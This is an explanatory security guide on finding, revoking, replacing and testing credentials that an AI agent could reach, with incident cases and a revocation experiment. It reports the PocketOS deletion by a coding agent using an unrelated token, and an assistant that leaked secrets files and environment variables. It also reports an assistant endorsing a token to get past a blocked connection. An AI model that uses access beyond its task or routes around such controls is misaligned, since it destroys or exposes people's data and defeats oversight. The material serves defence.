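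Some links depend on a condition, such as a password that works only from the office network. In an emergency, it is safer for responders to assume the agent could use the link unless they can show that it didn't meet the condition. They should also work from the permissions that applied during the incident. If an administrator restricted access to the configuration file yesterday, the assistant could still have read it last week.

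### PocketOS: a token with more power than its owner knew

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, kept its production database with the hosting company Railway. A coding agent deleted the database with one request to Railway's API. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave a first-hand account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to both, the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume, and the token had far more authority than its task required.

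Other details come from Crane's account. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, ran into a credential mismatch and deleted the volume to fix it. He says the deletion took nine seconds and used a token from a file unrelated to the task, which he had created for adding and removing web domains. He also published the agent's written explanation, in which it claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such text after the event and it may not reflect what produced the action. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* attributes the sequence of events to Crane and adds Railway's response.

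The two accounts conflict on the token system. Crane says every Railway token has full authority and customers cannot limit it. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, plus OAuth for outside applications. He says the token in this case had access to the whole account, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice of access level obvious. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup by the time of writing, more than 30 hours after the deletion. Railway later recovered the data, and its API now delays deletions by 48 hours.

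An inventory entry based on what Crane believed would have described the token as a tool for managing domains, and responders would have ranked it as a minor risk. Permissions in an inventory should therefore come from the issuer's settings and, where possible, from a harmless test. Railway's records could show that the token existed and what it allowed, but only a search of the user's machine would have shown that the agent could read it.

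### NordLayer: one token in a file of many

In the second case, the agent had a reason to open the file. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes how a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the entire file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

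Later the assistant worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then wrote a message admitting the leak and recommending that someone rotate the credentials.

The account comes from NordLayer, a security company whose monitoring product, AI Scout, observed the sessions. The article doesn't name the affected company or the assistant, and nobody independent has confirmed the details. The mechanism is plausible because a program that opens a text file normally receives all of it.

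In this case, an inventory would also have to include copies that a scan of the company's own machines cannot find. Ten sessions may have left ten copies of the configuration file's contents in the AI service's records, depending on how long the service keeps them. Deleting the file from the engineer's machine would not have removed those copies. The assistant also used environment variables, so removing one file may not make its credentials unreachable.

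### Tool servers, personal tokens and integrations

An MCP server needs two entries, because its own credential is separate from the agent's. Developers often keep the server's credential in a plain-text configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub and verified 2,117 (about 9%) as valid. Responders should also examine the machine that runs the server, because a server with broad access to its host can read other programs' credentials. Automated build machines deserve particular attention. They made up 59% of the 6,943 machines GitGuardian analysed that had been infected in the Shai-Hulud 2 software supply-chain attack.

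Employees can create tokens that administrators don't expect. In a second incident that NordLayer reported, an employee wanted an assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, a documentation platform, but the company's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether creating an API token would get around this, and the assistant confirmed that it would. Such a token belongs to the employee, so a review of service accounts would miss it. Responders have to ask each issuer for a list of personal tokens too, including those of former employees.

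Third-party integrations put credentials on machines that the company cannot scan. Railway suffered a break-in in October 2026. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the intruder obtained and decrypted some customers' variables, in at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Variables are settings that customers store for their programs, often including passwords and API keys. A customer that had searched only its own machines would not have known which credentials to replace. The inventory should therefore record every outside service that holds a copy of a credential, even if the company also keeps that credential in its own secrets manager.

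### The fields of an entry

During an incident, the person reading the inventory may never have worked with the credential, so each entry should contain everything that person needs to revoke and replace it. The entry for the release assistant's database password might read as follows.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's own database server |
| Owner | The lead of the web application team, with a named deputy |
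| Consumers | The web application, the release tests and a nightly report |
| Permissions | Read and change every table, including the one that holds the partner's token |
| Copies | The shared configuration file, disk backups and any agent transcript that printed the file |
| Expiry | None |
| Revocation command | Disable the database account, then close its open connections |
| Replacement procedure | Create a second account, move the three consumers to it, then disable the first |
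| Last test | 14 March: the new password worked, but nobody tried the old one |

GitGuardian's checklist for service accounts has eight questions: whether the credential is valid, whether it has leaked, what it can access, what uses it, which secrets manager holds it, where else it exists, who owns it and how to undo a failed rotation. These questions suit a planned rotation. In an emergency, responders also need the exact revocation command and the date it was last tested, because they may have to act before they can find the owner.

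To decide whether to accept an outage, responders have to weigh what will break if the company revokes the credential (the "consumers" field) against what an attacker could do if it doesn't (the "permissions" field). The field for copies is the most likely to be out of date, since anyone who can read a credential can copy it without telling the owner.

### What current guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys when the keys are static, shared among several agents or poorly protected. It also warns about third-party components with excessive privileges and systems that check permissions only at start-up. A credential inventory should therefore show which agents share a key, and organisations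 should update it whenever an agent gains a tool.

Early in 2026, NIST was still asking such basic questions as what metadata an agent's identity needs, whether it should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST suggested SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as one way to create and revoke agent identities. The project concentrates on agents inside enterprises and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later.

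NIST published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August. According to a summary on the Japanese technology site @IT, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warns that agents may find leftover credentials and use them to widen their access, and that agents running under a user's own account are hard to track in a central register. A list of assigned credentials would leave both gaps.

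*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with ten tenets, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. It should also have minimal, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that existing technology doesn't fully meet every tenet, and it has not yet published its detailed practice guide. Separate identities would make assigned credentials much easier to list, but they would not reveal an old key on a build machine's disk.

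OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the top ten risks for "non-human identities" such as service accounts. GitGuardian reports that the first is improper offboarding, which means failing to remove an identity that is no longer needed. The list also includes leaked secrets, excessive privileges, long-lived secrets and reuse of one identity for several purposes. These categories help a company decide which credentials to fix first but don't explain how to find them.

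The federal incident practices of October 2026 tell operators to revoke the credentials an agent accessed. They also refer to a federal report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes. The TechRadar article therefore goes too far when it criticises the practices for omitting the identity and token layer. But the practices address incidents during the training and evaluation of frontier models, so an ordinary company that uses agents has to work out much of the inventory for itself.

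### Why an inventory cannot prove itself complete

An inventory can't establish that an agent has no other credentials within reach, because the list of places searched may be incomplete. Searching more places reduces the number of gaps but doesn't remove this problem. The inventory can also be out of date within a minute, because an agent or employee can create a new token after the search ends.

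The reachability graph has the same weakness in a more serious form. It is complete only for the starting points and links that the responders know about. If nobody realises that the shared configuration file contains a secrets-manager login, the graph omits that login, the payment key, the backup key and the administrator's password. The final pass would still add nothing new, so the graph would look complete with four credentials missing.

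The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of how many credentials both missed. Suppose a scan finds 200 live credentials and the logs show 150, with 120 appearing in both. Together they contain 230 different credentials. The scan found 120 of the 150 credentials in the logs, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all live credentials, the total would be 200 ÷ 0.8 = 250, and both sources would have missed about 20.

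This estimate assumes that a credential found in one source is no more or less likely to appear in the other. In practice, a token on an employee's personal account may be missing from both the scan and the logs, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate can reveal gaps in an inventory, but even an estimate of zero missing credentials would not prove that the inventory is complete.

Responders should record which places they did not search and which issuers did not reply, so that whoever declares the incident over knows what remains uncertain. A rotation drill can reveal some unrecorded consumers of a credential, because they fail when the old credential stops working, but only if someone already knew to rotate that credential.

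## Revoking, replacing and testing credentials, step by step

Once responders know which credentials an agent could reach, they have to decide whether to revoke each one immediately or replace it first. Revoking it immediately shuts out an intruder sooner but may cut off legitimate programs that still need it, while replacing it first keeps those programs running.

### Planned rotation

For a routine change, Google Cloud's *Service account key rotation* lists five steps:

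1. Identify the keys that are due for replacement.
2. Create new keys for the same service accounts.
3. Replace the old keys with the new ones in every application.
4. Disable the old keys and watch the applications for failures.
5. Delete the old keys.

Both keys work until step 4, so each application can switch when it is ready. This overlap is possible only if the issuer allows two valid credentials at once. An AWS user account can have up to two access keys, as Tenable's *Reducing the Risk from Misused AWS IAM User Access Keys* explains, and administrators can deactivate and reactivate them. If an earlier rotation stopped after step 3, the account already has two keys, and someone has to delete one before another rotation can start.

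For some credentials, the old and new versions can't both work at the same time. On Google Cloud, for example, resetting the secret that identifies an OAuth application causes an outage until the application has the new one. In such cases, GitGuardian advises teams to prepare and test a rollback, and to have someone watch the systems known to use the credential during the change. For a database password, teams can use a second account, as in the inventory entry for the release assistant.

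Step 3 is complete only when every program has switched to the new credential. A program may read its password only at start-up and keep using the old one until someone restarts it. If the issuer shows when each key was last used, the old key's date should stop advancing before anyone disables it. Disabling the key in step 4 then exposes any program that this check missed, and reactivating it quickly restores that program's access.

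Google Cloud recommends waiting at least 24 hours between disabling a service account and deleting it. A nightly report that still needs the account will fail within that time, but a monthly job might not fail until weeks after the deletion. The wait should therefore be at least as long as the longest known interval between uses.

Google recommends rotating keys at least every 90 days. It advises against using keys with a built-in expiry date for rotation, because a missed replacement then causes an outage. It also advises against storing service account keys in another cloud provider's secrets manager, because an application that can read the stored key already has an identity that the provider recognises, and could use that identity directly instead of the key.

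### Emergency rotation and the cost of waiting

While the old and new credentials overlap, an intruder's copy of the old one still works. Emergency rotation removes the overlap by revoking the old credential first. When Google's monitoring finds a service account key on a public page, Google Cloud suggests revoking the key immediately as the first step, and warns that this may affect operations. Google's general guide to compromised credentials is more cautious and normally recommends creating the replacement before revoking the old credential.

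A rough calculation helps with the choice. Suppose it takes *h* hours to give every consumer a new credential. An outage costs *b* per hour, misuse costs *m* per hour, and *p* is the probability that an intruder has the old credential and will use it. Revoking first costs about *b* × *h*, and replacing first has an expected cost of about *p* × *m* × *h*. Revoking first is therefore cheaper if

*p* × *m* > *b*.

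Say an outage of the web application in the running example costs $4,000 an hour, misuse of its database costs $100,000 an hour, and replacing the password takes three hours. Revoking first costs $12,000. Replacing first has an expected cost of $30,000 if *p* is 10%, but only $3,000 if *p* is 1%. The two options cost the same if *p* is 4%.

Damage rarely builds up at a steady rate. The agent at PocketOS deleted a production database with a single request, and an intruder can copy a small table in seconds. This favours revoking first, unless the damage has already happened. However, the estimate of *b* may be too low, because unrecorded consumers will also fail. The probability *p* is usually a guess, although some facts should raise it sharply. GitGuardian argues that a live credential in a public repository justifies accepting some disruption, since automated attackers may already have it.

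Other measures can reduce the misuse without a full outage. If the agent misbehaved but nobody else obtained its credentials, stopping the agent and isolating its machine may lower *p* enough for a planned rotation. A firewall could block all connections to the database except those from the web application's server during the three hours the replacement takes. Google Cloud customers can add a rule that denies a service account access to sensitive functions while they investigate.

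Some intrusions justify a very large outage. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had entered US government networks through malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a network management product. SecurityWeek reported that the recovery plan required agencies that had found the intruders inside their networks to disconnect from the internet for three to five days.

### The order of actions in an emergency

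The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that plan. Its *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) required agencies to establish which systems trusted one another and then carry out the steps in the order given. According to MeriTalk, a CISA official said organisations have struggled with the sequence for years. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced software that assembles a plan from a database of individual countermeasures.

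Cloud providers and identity systems have their own procedures for their own credentials. Combined for an AI agent whose process the operator has already stopped, they give this order:

1. Stop the issue of new credentials.
2. Disable the agent's accounts.
3. End its sessions and revoke its refresh tokens.
4. Replace any signing keys it could reach.
5. Replace shared secrets and certificates.

Responders first stop new credentials from being issued, because an intruder who can still obtain them can replace them as fast as responders revoke them. On Google Cloud, administrators remove the role that lets an account create tokens for a service account. They can also block anyone in the organisation from creating service account keys. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys*, the usual owner and editor roles don't include permission to lift this ban.

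Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes a policy that blocks tokens for every agent identity in an organisation. An agent identity is an account type that Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, provides for AI agents. Microsoft recommends trying the policy in report-only mode, which records what it would have blocked. The published steps leave the policy in that mode, so following them exactly does not yet block anything. It is better to run the trial before an incident, when there is time to study the results.

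When disabling accounts, responders have to choose how many agents to stop. Entra ID creates agents from a template called a blueprint, and Microsoft gives the example of a company that disables all its sales assistants through one blueprint. Disabling only the agent that misbehaved may not be enough because, as Datadog Security Labs warns, someone who can add a credential to a blueprint can access every agent created from it. Some older agents run as ordinary application accounts without an agent identity, so a policy for agent identities would miss them.

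If the agent worked through an employee's account, Microsoft recommends disabling the account, then revoking its refresh tokens, then disabling the employee's registered devices. If the company also runs its own directory servers, administrators should reset the password there twice. This reduces the risk that an intruder logs in with a stolen hash, a scrambled form of the password, while the servers are still copying the change to one another.

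The commands for ending sessions differ in how much they stop. Google Cloud lets a responder who has a copy of a user's token revoke it. Revoking either the refresh token or the access token invalidates the other, which is more than the OAuth standard requires. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* gives a broader command, which applies the cutoff rule described earlier to a whole role. It sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future, and legitimate users may lose unsaved work. The AWS command-line tool also stores old session credentials until they expire, so a legitimate job may keep failing until someone deletes the stored copy.

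AWS can also block one agent's sessions without affecting other sessions that use the same role. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes a label called the source identity, which nobody can change once it is set and which stays with a session when it switches to another role. A rule that names the label can therefore still apply to an agent after it switches roles, but only if the company attached the label when the session began.

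At the other extreme, an administrator can revoke the refresh tokens of everyone in an organisation. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* warns that this may disrupt operations because every user has to log in again. Google advises security teams to write the script for a mass revocation in advance and test it on a few users.

Signing keys come next if the agent could have reached them. Microsoft explains that the SolarWinds intruders used stolen token-signing certificates to forge tokens for any existing user, including highly privileged ones. With such a key, an intruder could log in as the administrator doing the rotation and read the new passwords.

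In Dark Reading's *The Long Road to Rebuilding Trust After Golden SAML-Like Attacks*, Doug Bienstock of the security company Mandiant recommends rotating these certificates twice in rapid succession in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), Microsoft's software for extending a company's logins to outside applications. AD FS can keep the previous certificate as a trusted secondary one, so the first rotation may leave the stolen certificate trusted, and the second removes it.

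Responders replace shared secrets and certificates last because many consumers need the new ones, and an intruder who still has a live session could read them. This order applies only to delivering new credentials. Responders can revoke an old one at any time, so they should not wait for step 5 to cancel a payment key that an intruder is using.

Afterwards, responders have to look for anything the agent or intruder left behind. Google advises searching the logs for service account keys, user accounts and remote-login keys created during the incident. In the SolarWinds case, CISA had agencies watch their networks closely for another 60 days because the intruder had shown extreme patience, as Alder reported in *The HIPAA Journal*.

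### Delivering the new secret

Replacing a secret does not keep out an intruder who can read the replacement. Suppose the release assistant's company creates a new database password and writes it into the shared configuration file, as usual. An intruder who still controls the build machine can read it there as soon as the web application can. The database would still show a successful rotation, and the old password would fail when tested.

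Email can fail in the same way. If a colleague emails the new password to the release manager before she withdraws the assistant's access to her mailbox, anyone with the assistant's refresh token can read the message. CISA tells agencies to discuss the recovery plan over a separate channel that doesn't depend on compromised systems.

Responders also need to clean or rebuild a compromised machine before anyone logs in on it again. Google Cloud warns that an intruder with lasting access to a developer's workstation may copy the new tokens after the developer reauthenticates. Even on a clean machine, an administrator who creates a service account key in Google's web console can accidentally leave a copy in the downloads folder, where most browsers save it.

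The reachability graph shows which replacements have to wait. If credential A gives access to the place that holds credential B, responders must invalidate A before they put a new B there. In the example, if the company stored a new payment key before revoking the web application's login to the secrets manager, an intruder could use that login to fetch the new key.

Some graphs contain loops. For example, the backup might hold an old copy of the secrets-manager login, and that login gives access to the backup's key. Replacing the credentials one at a time is then unsafe in any order. The company has to revoke every credential in the loop and then deliver the replacements by a route outside the loop, such as entering them by hand on a newly built machine.

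### Central revocation and its limits

A central system can withdraw many credentials in one action. An identity provider, which handles logins for many applications, can stop issuing tokens to the agent. A gateway that makes requests on the agent's behalf can close the agent's connection. An administrator can cancel the agent's login to a secrets manager, and some secrets managers can also change the stored passwords automatically.

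These actions affect only credentials that the central system issues or handles. According to Microsoft, Entra ID cannot directly revoke a session that an application created for itself after the user logged in. The application might not send the user back to Entra ID to be checked again while that session lasts. If the company synchronises account changes to the application, the application can end the session when it receives the change. Entra ID typically sends these changes every 20 to 40 minutes.

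Closing a gateway connection or cancelling a login to a secrets manager also leaves any key that the agent has already read working.

One action at the identity provider could affect the release assistant's repository token, cloud session and mailbox access if those services rely on the provider. It would not affect the database password, the supplier's API key or the client certificate, which are also the credentials that nobody assigned to the assistant.

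Central revocation needs preparation too. *Revoke user access*, AWS's procedure for logins through its central service, assumes that administrators have already created a policy that can deny a user all access. AWS recommends automating the steps.

### Disabling and deleting accounts

Disabling or deleting a service account cuts off the programs that use it, but disabling is easier to undo. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service accounts* recommends disabling an account before deleting it, because an administrator can enable it again if an important application fails.

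A deleted account is harder to bring back. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts*, administrators have 30 days to restore it, after which even Google's support staff cannot recover it. A new account with the same name doesn't inherit the old one's permissions, and administrators have to delete it before they can restore the original.

When an administrator deletes an agent identity blueprint in Microsoft Entra ID, the system also deletes the agents created from it, but Microsoft notes that this may happen hours or days later. Restoring the blueprint after the agents are deleted doesn't restore them, so the administrator has to recover them one by one. To stop the agents immediately, it is safer to disable them first and delete them later.

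The effect on existing sessions varies by provider. Disabling a Google service account immediately cuts off every program that uses it, even though Google cannot revoke the access tokens those programs hold. The tokens last 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the organisation has allowed longer lifetimes. If an administrator re-enables the account after 20 minutes, a stolen 60-minute token could work for another 40 minutes. Google Cloud therefore tells administrators to wait for the full token lifetime before re-enabling the account.

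After a user is disabled in Entra ID, their access tokens can keep working for up to an hour by default. AWS checks permissions at every request, so a new denial also applies to open sessions, although it may take a few minutes to take effect everywhere. Removing permissions from the role may not block all access, because a storage bucket's own policy can also grant it. AWS advises adding an explicit denial to that policy as well.

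### Replacing a certificate

A certificate takes more work to replace than a password, because its private key, the programs that use it and the systems that check it can all be on different machines. A planned replacement has six steps:

1. Generate a new private key on the machine that will use it, and have the certificate authority issue a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Install the new certificate on every machine that used the old one.
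3. Reload or restart the programs, which may still have the old certificate in memory.
4. Connect to each program's counterpart and compare serial numbers to confirm that the new certificate is in use.
5. Ask the certificate authority to revoke the old certificate.
6. Check that every verifier rejects it.

In an emergency, step 5 moves to the front, and the programs stop working until they have the new certificate.

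Some renewal tools keep the old private key by default and only extend the certificate's validity dates. This is useless after a theft, because certificates are public and an intruder who copied the private key could use it with the renewed certificate.

CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* shows how easily an administrator could miss a machine. After rotating the token-signing certificates, the administrator has to send the new certificate information to Microsoft's cloud service, which checks the signatures. The administrator then revokes and replaces the certificates that protect network connections, which requires one command on the main AD FS server and a different one on the proxy server in front of it.

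Verifiers may not check for revocation, so the release assistant's company can block the old certificate's serial number at its package registry. The registry then refuses the certificate even if it hasn't downloaded a revocation list. The final check needs a completely new connection, because two machines that connected recently can resume their earlier session without exchanging certificates again. A resumed connection may therefore succeed even after the registry has started to refuse the certificate.

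### The negative test

The only direct way to check whether a credential has stopped working is to try it. A negative test is an attempt to use the old credential, and it passes only if the verifier rejects that credential.

A Google API key can keep working after the console says it can no longer make requests, so the console's message is not enough to confirm revocation. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026), of the security company Aikido, created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests per second until Google had refused them all for several minutes. In ten trials, the last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16.

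Success rates also varied between trials, with 79% of requests succeeding one minute after deletion in one trial and 5% in another. In a separate trial, Google accepted 82% of requests made in the first minute from a machine in the eastern United States, 60% from Europe and 32% from south-east Asia. Google first declined to fix the delay but reopened the report on 22 May 2026, so these figures may have changed since.

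A single refusal therefore proves little. If a fraction *q* of a provider's servers still accept the key and each request reaches a server at random, the probability that all *n* test requests fail is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 5%, ten requests would all fail about 60% of the time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the key was dead. It takes 59 requests to reduce that risk to 5%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a provider may keep sending one tester's requests to the same few servers.

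A sound test has several requirements:

- The request must need a credential. A public page would load with a dead key, or with none.
- The operation should be harmless, such as reading a project's name, in case the old credential still works.
- The tester should work from outside the company's network, because a firewall could otherwise hide a live credential or make a dead one look live.
- The test should cover every verifier and region that accepts the credential.
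- The tester should repeat it after the longest cache time has passed.
- A working credential must make the same request from the same place at the same time, as a control.

The result depends on both requests.

| Old credential | Working credential | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Accepted | The old credential is still live |
| Refused as invalid | Accepted | The old credential has stopped working at this verifier |
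| No reply before the timeout | Accepted | Unknown: the network may have lost the request, or the provider may be limiting traffic |
| Permission error | Accepted | Unknown: the verifier may recognise the credential and refuse only this operation |
| Any failure | Refused or no reply | The test itself is faulty |

Sending a made-up credential can help interpret an unclear error. If the verifier replies differently to the made-up credential than to the old one, it probably still recognises the old one.

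Temporary AWS sessions are an exception. According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, a block changes only their permissions, so the tester should expect a permission error. For a convincing test, the tester should use an operation that worked with the same session just before the block and still works with a new session of the role. The request that reports which account a credential belongs to is a poor choice because AWS answers it even if a policy denies everything.

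The test requires a copy of the old secret, which should stay on a secure machine until the test is over. Testing a refresh token adds a risk, because a successful attempt produces a new access token that someone then has to revoke.

Logs can supplement the test by showing whether anyone else is still using the credential. Leon advises treating the deletion of a Google API key as a 30-minute operation and watching for successful requests during that time. Refused requests are less informative because Google's console groups requests from all deleted keys under one "unknown" label, so a refused request could come from an intruder or from a forgotten program with an unrelated old key.

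Borah (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agent Identities* that no agent should enter production without a tested revocation path "measured in seconds". Borah works for a company that sells security products for agents, and the article gives no measurements to support this threshold. The threshold is realistic for some credentials. Leon found that deleted service account keys stopped working after about five seconds and a newer type of Gemini key after about a minute. Customers could not meet the threshold with the older Google keys, however well they had prepared.

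Borah also recommends that companies report how long a credential remains usable after it is compromised. He claims that this time cannot be short unless the company knows its credentials well, but that is true only if the measurement includes credentials missing from the inventory. A company that times only the revocations it has practised could report a few seconds and still have a forgotten key in use.

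### The release assistant, credential by credential

Suppose the company has stopped the assistant, isolated the build machine, and decided that theft is likely enough to revoke the credentials first. The delays in the table are estimates for this example, measured from the order to revoke.

| Credential | Action | Expected delay | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository token | Revoke it at the code-hosting service | Under a minute | The service rejects the old token as invalid when it asks for the repository's name, and a new token gets the name |
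| Temporary cloud session | Stop the job from requesting sessions, then block earlier sessions of its role and of any role it entered | 30 seconds to a few minutes | The old session can no longer list the package folder, a new session can, and the old one also fails after its expiry time |
| Database password | Disable the account, close its open connections and give its three consumers a new account | Seconds for the old password, about three hours for all consumers to recover | The old login fails, the new one works, and the server shows no connection under the old account |
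| Supplier's API key | Cancel it on the supplier's website or through its support staff | Minutes to five hours | Each of the supplier's regional addresses rejects the old key repeatedly for 30 minutes and accepts a new one |
| Client certificate | Block its serial number at the registry, revoke it and issue new certificates with new private keys | Seconds with the block, up to two days if the registry relies on daily lists | A completely new connection with the old certificate fails, and one with a new certificate succeeds |
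| User's OAuth refresh token | Have the release manager withdraw her approval in her account settings | Up to 65 minutes for access tokens already issued | The authorization server refuses to renew access, the last access token fails, and another approved application can still read the mailbox |

The company should work in a different order from the table. It should first stop the job from requesting cloud sessions and have the release manager withdraw her approval, so that nobody can read new secrets in her mailbox. It should also deal with the repository token early, because an altered build script could expose the new credentials. It makes sense to contact the supplier early too, since the company can do other work while it waits for a reply.

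The shared configuration file also held the web application's login to the secrets manager, so the company must revoke that login before storing any replacement credentials in the secrets manager, including the new database password. It should then give the new password directly to the web application, the tests and the nightly report, and leave it out of the shared file.

If everything goes as expected, the company can confirm within about 65 minutes that five of the six old credentials no longer work. The sixth, the supplier's key, may take five hours. Until a test shows that the supplier rejects it, the company has to treat that key as live and watch the supplier's logs for requests it can't explain.

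## Experiments on revocation and on agents that search for secrets

A negative test shows whether one verifier refuses one credential, but an agent may work through many gateways, the servers that check its requests and pass them to tools. An operator who cannot test every gateway may rely on a message confirming that the revocation has arrived. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested how much such a message proves.

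### Six stages between the order and its effect

The experiments concern a signed permission that lets an agent call a tool until an expiry time. Each gateway keeps a copy of the permission so it doesn't have to ask the issuer about every call. Liu and colleagues divide its revocation into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The issuer's records |
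| C1, queued | The sending system has stored a signed notice for delivery | The sender's queue |
| C2, transport acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed that it got the notice | A success code |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has checked the notice and saved it | The receiver's database |
| C4, gateway enforced | Every gateway has saved an instruction to refuse the permission | A receipt from each gateway |
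| C5, effect prevented | No revoked call has changed anything during a set period | The files or database that the calls would have changed |

For a permission *e*, the gateways *G*(*e*) that might accept it and an observation period *W*, the revocation is complete if

*C0*(*e*) and, for every gateway *g* in *G*(*e*), *C4*(*g*, *e*) and *C5*(*g*, *e*, *W*).

This condition leaves out C1 to C3 because they only track the notice on its way. It requires both C4 and C5 because a faulty gateway could send a receipt and still let a call through, and seeing no effects might only mean that the agent made no calls.

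Under existing standards, systems report earlier stages of revocation. Liu and colleagues point out that even the optional completion message in the draft Global Token Revocation specification confirms only that the issuer has finished its work, and the issuer can send it without receipts from gateways.

### A fault after the acknowledgement

The main experiment used 16 cloud hosts. Eight were gateways. Two were receivers, A and B, and each passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. The other six ran Keycloak (an open-source login server), its database, a file service, a second database, the program that sent the calls and a controller for the fault.

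The researchers prepared 225 calls, of which 112 would each create a file and 113 would each add a database row. They created the fault with a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only its messages to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the gateways could still reach the files and the database, so a general outage could not explain the results.

The researchers ran 30 paired blocks. Each block had a phase with normal delivery and a phase with the fault, and their order alternated between blocks. A recovery phase without the firewall rule followed each fault phase. In every phase, the researchers opened a login session, ended it to trigger the revocation, and then sent all 225 calls. They counted effects by inspecting the files and database rows directly.

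| Phase | Receiver B's reply to Keycloak | Receipts from B's gateways | Revoked calls that took effect, per block | Total over 30 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Success | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |
| Fault | Success | 0 | 112 of 225 (49.78%) | 3,360 of 6,750 |
| Recovery | Success, from the fault phase | 4 | 0 of 225 | 0 of 6,750 |

Receiver B acknowledged and saved the notice in every fault phase, so an operator watching only the receivers would have seen no difference from normal delivery. A second run on a separate set of 16 hosts gave the same counts.

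The counts match closely because the layout determined them. The researchers assigned calls to gateways in rotation, which gave receiver B's four gateways 112 of the 225 calls, or 49.78%. If receiver B had served only one gateway with 28 calls, the share would have been 12.4%. Liu and colleagues therefore report no significance test and warn against reading 49.78% as an incident rate. The experiment shows that the gap can occur and what happens when it does, but not how often it occurs in real systems.

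It also tested only one kind of fault in one cloud region, using a Keycloak notification feature that is still experimental. The researchers wrote the receivers, the gateways and the software that revokes an agent's permission in response to a Keycloak logout. They don't attribute the gap to a defect in Keycloak.

A smaller experiment suggests why such a gap might persist. Keycloak can send notices to a receiver, or the receiver can poll for them at intervals. In one test, a gateway accepted calls before its receiver had polled, and it refused all 225 calls after the receiver polled once. But Keycloak treats a notice as delivered once a receiver acknowledges it, so later polls won't return it. Someone has to spot that the gateways' receipts are missing and start a repair.

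### The same fault with other software and a live agent

To check whether the result depended on their own gateway code, the researchers repeated the test with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for access decisions, and a different fault-injection tool. Again, 112 of 225 revoked calls took effect. This version ran on a single machine.

Another test replaced the fixed list of calls with a live agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks for agents that use MCP tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and chose each call after seeing the result of the last one. It attempted ten tasks twice under each of three conditions, for a total of 60 runs: no revocation, revocation with normal delivery, and revocation with the fault. In the two revocation conditions, the researchers revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call.

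With normal delivery, the agent made 31 later calls in 17 of the 20 runs, and the gateways denied them all. In the other three runs, it stopped after the first call. Under the fault, it made 344 later calls in 18 runs. The gateways allowed every one, and 145 changes to files or the database followed.

The two call counts don't measure how much harm a revocation prevents, because the agent often stopped early after a refusal, while a successful call led it to make more. The agent also completed only 4 of its 60 tasks, so a more capable agent may behave differently with access that should have ended.

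### Why acknowledgements cannot establish completion

Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on stages C0 to C3 can reliably identify a complete revocation. They compare two possible runs:

1. The issuer records the revocation, and the receiver acknowledges and saves the notice. Every gateway then installs the refusal, and no call takes effect.
2. The same events occur up to the point where the receiver saves the notice. One gateway then fails to get it and keeps its old copy of the permission, and one call takes effect.

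An observer who sees only C0 to C3 has identical evidence in both runs and must give the same answer for both. That answer will be wrong for one of them, because "complete" is correct only for the first run. Collecting the same kind of evidence more carefully would not help.

The proof does not rule out extra assumptions that would make receipts unnecessary. Suppose every gateway refuses all calls after 30 seconds without contact from its receiver. An operator could then wait out that limit instead of collecting receipts, as long as the gateways really do behave this way. Expiry gives a similar guarantee for a credential that nobody can renew. The 30-second limit would reduce availability, because a broken connection to the receiver would also block legitimate agents.

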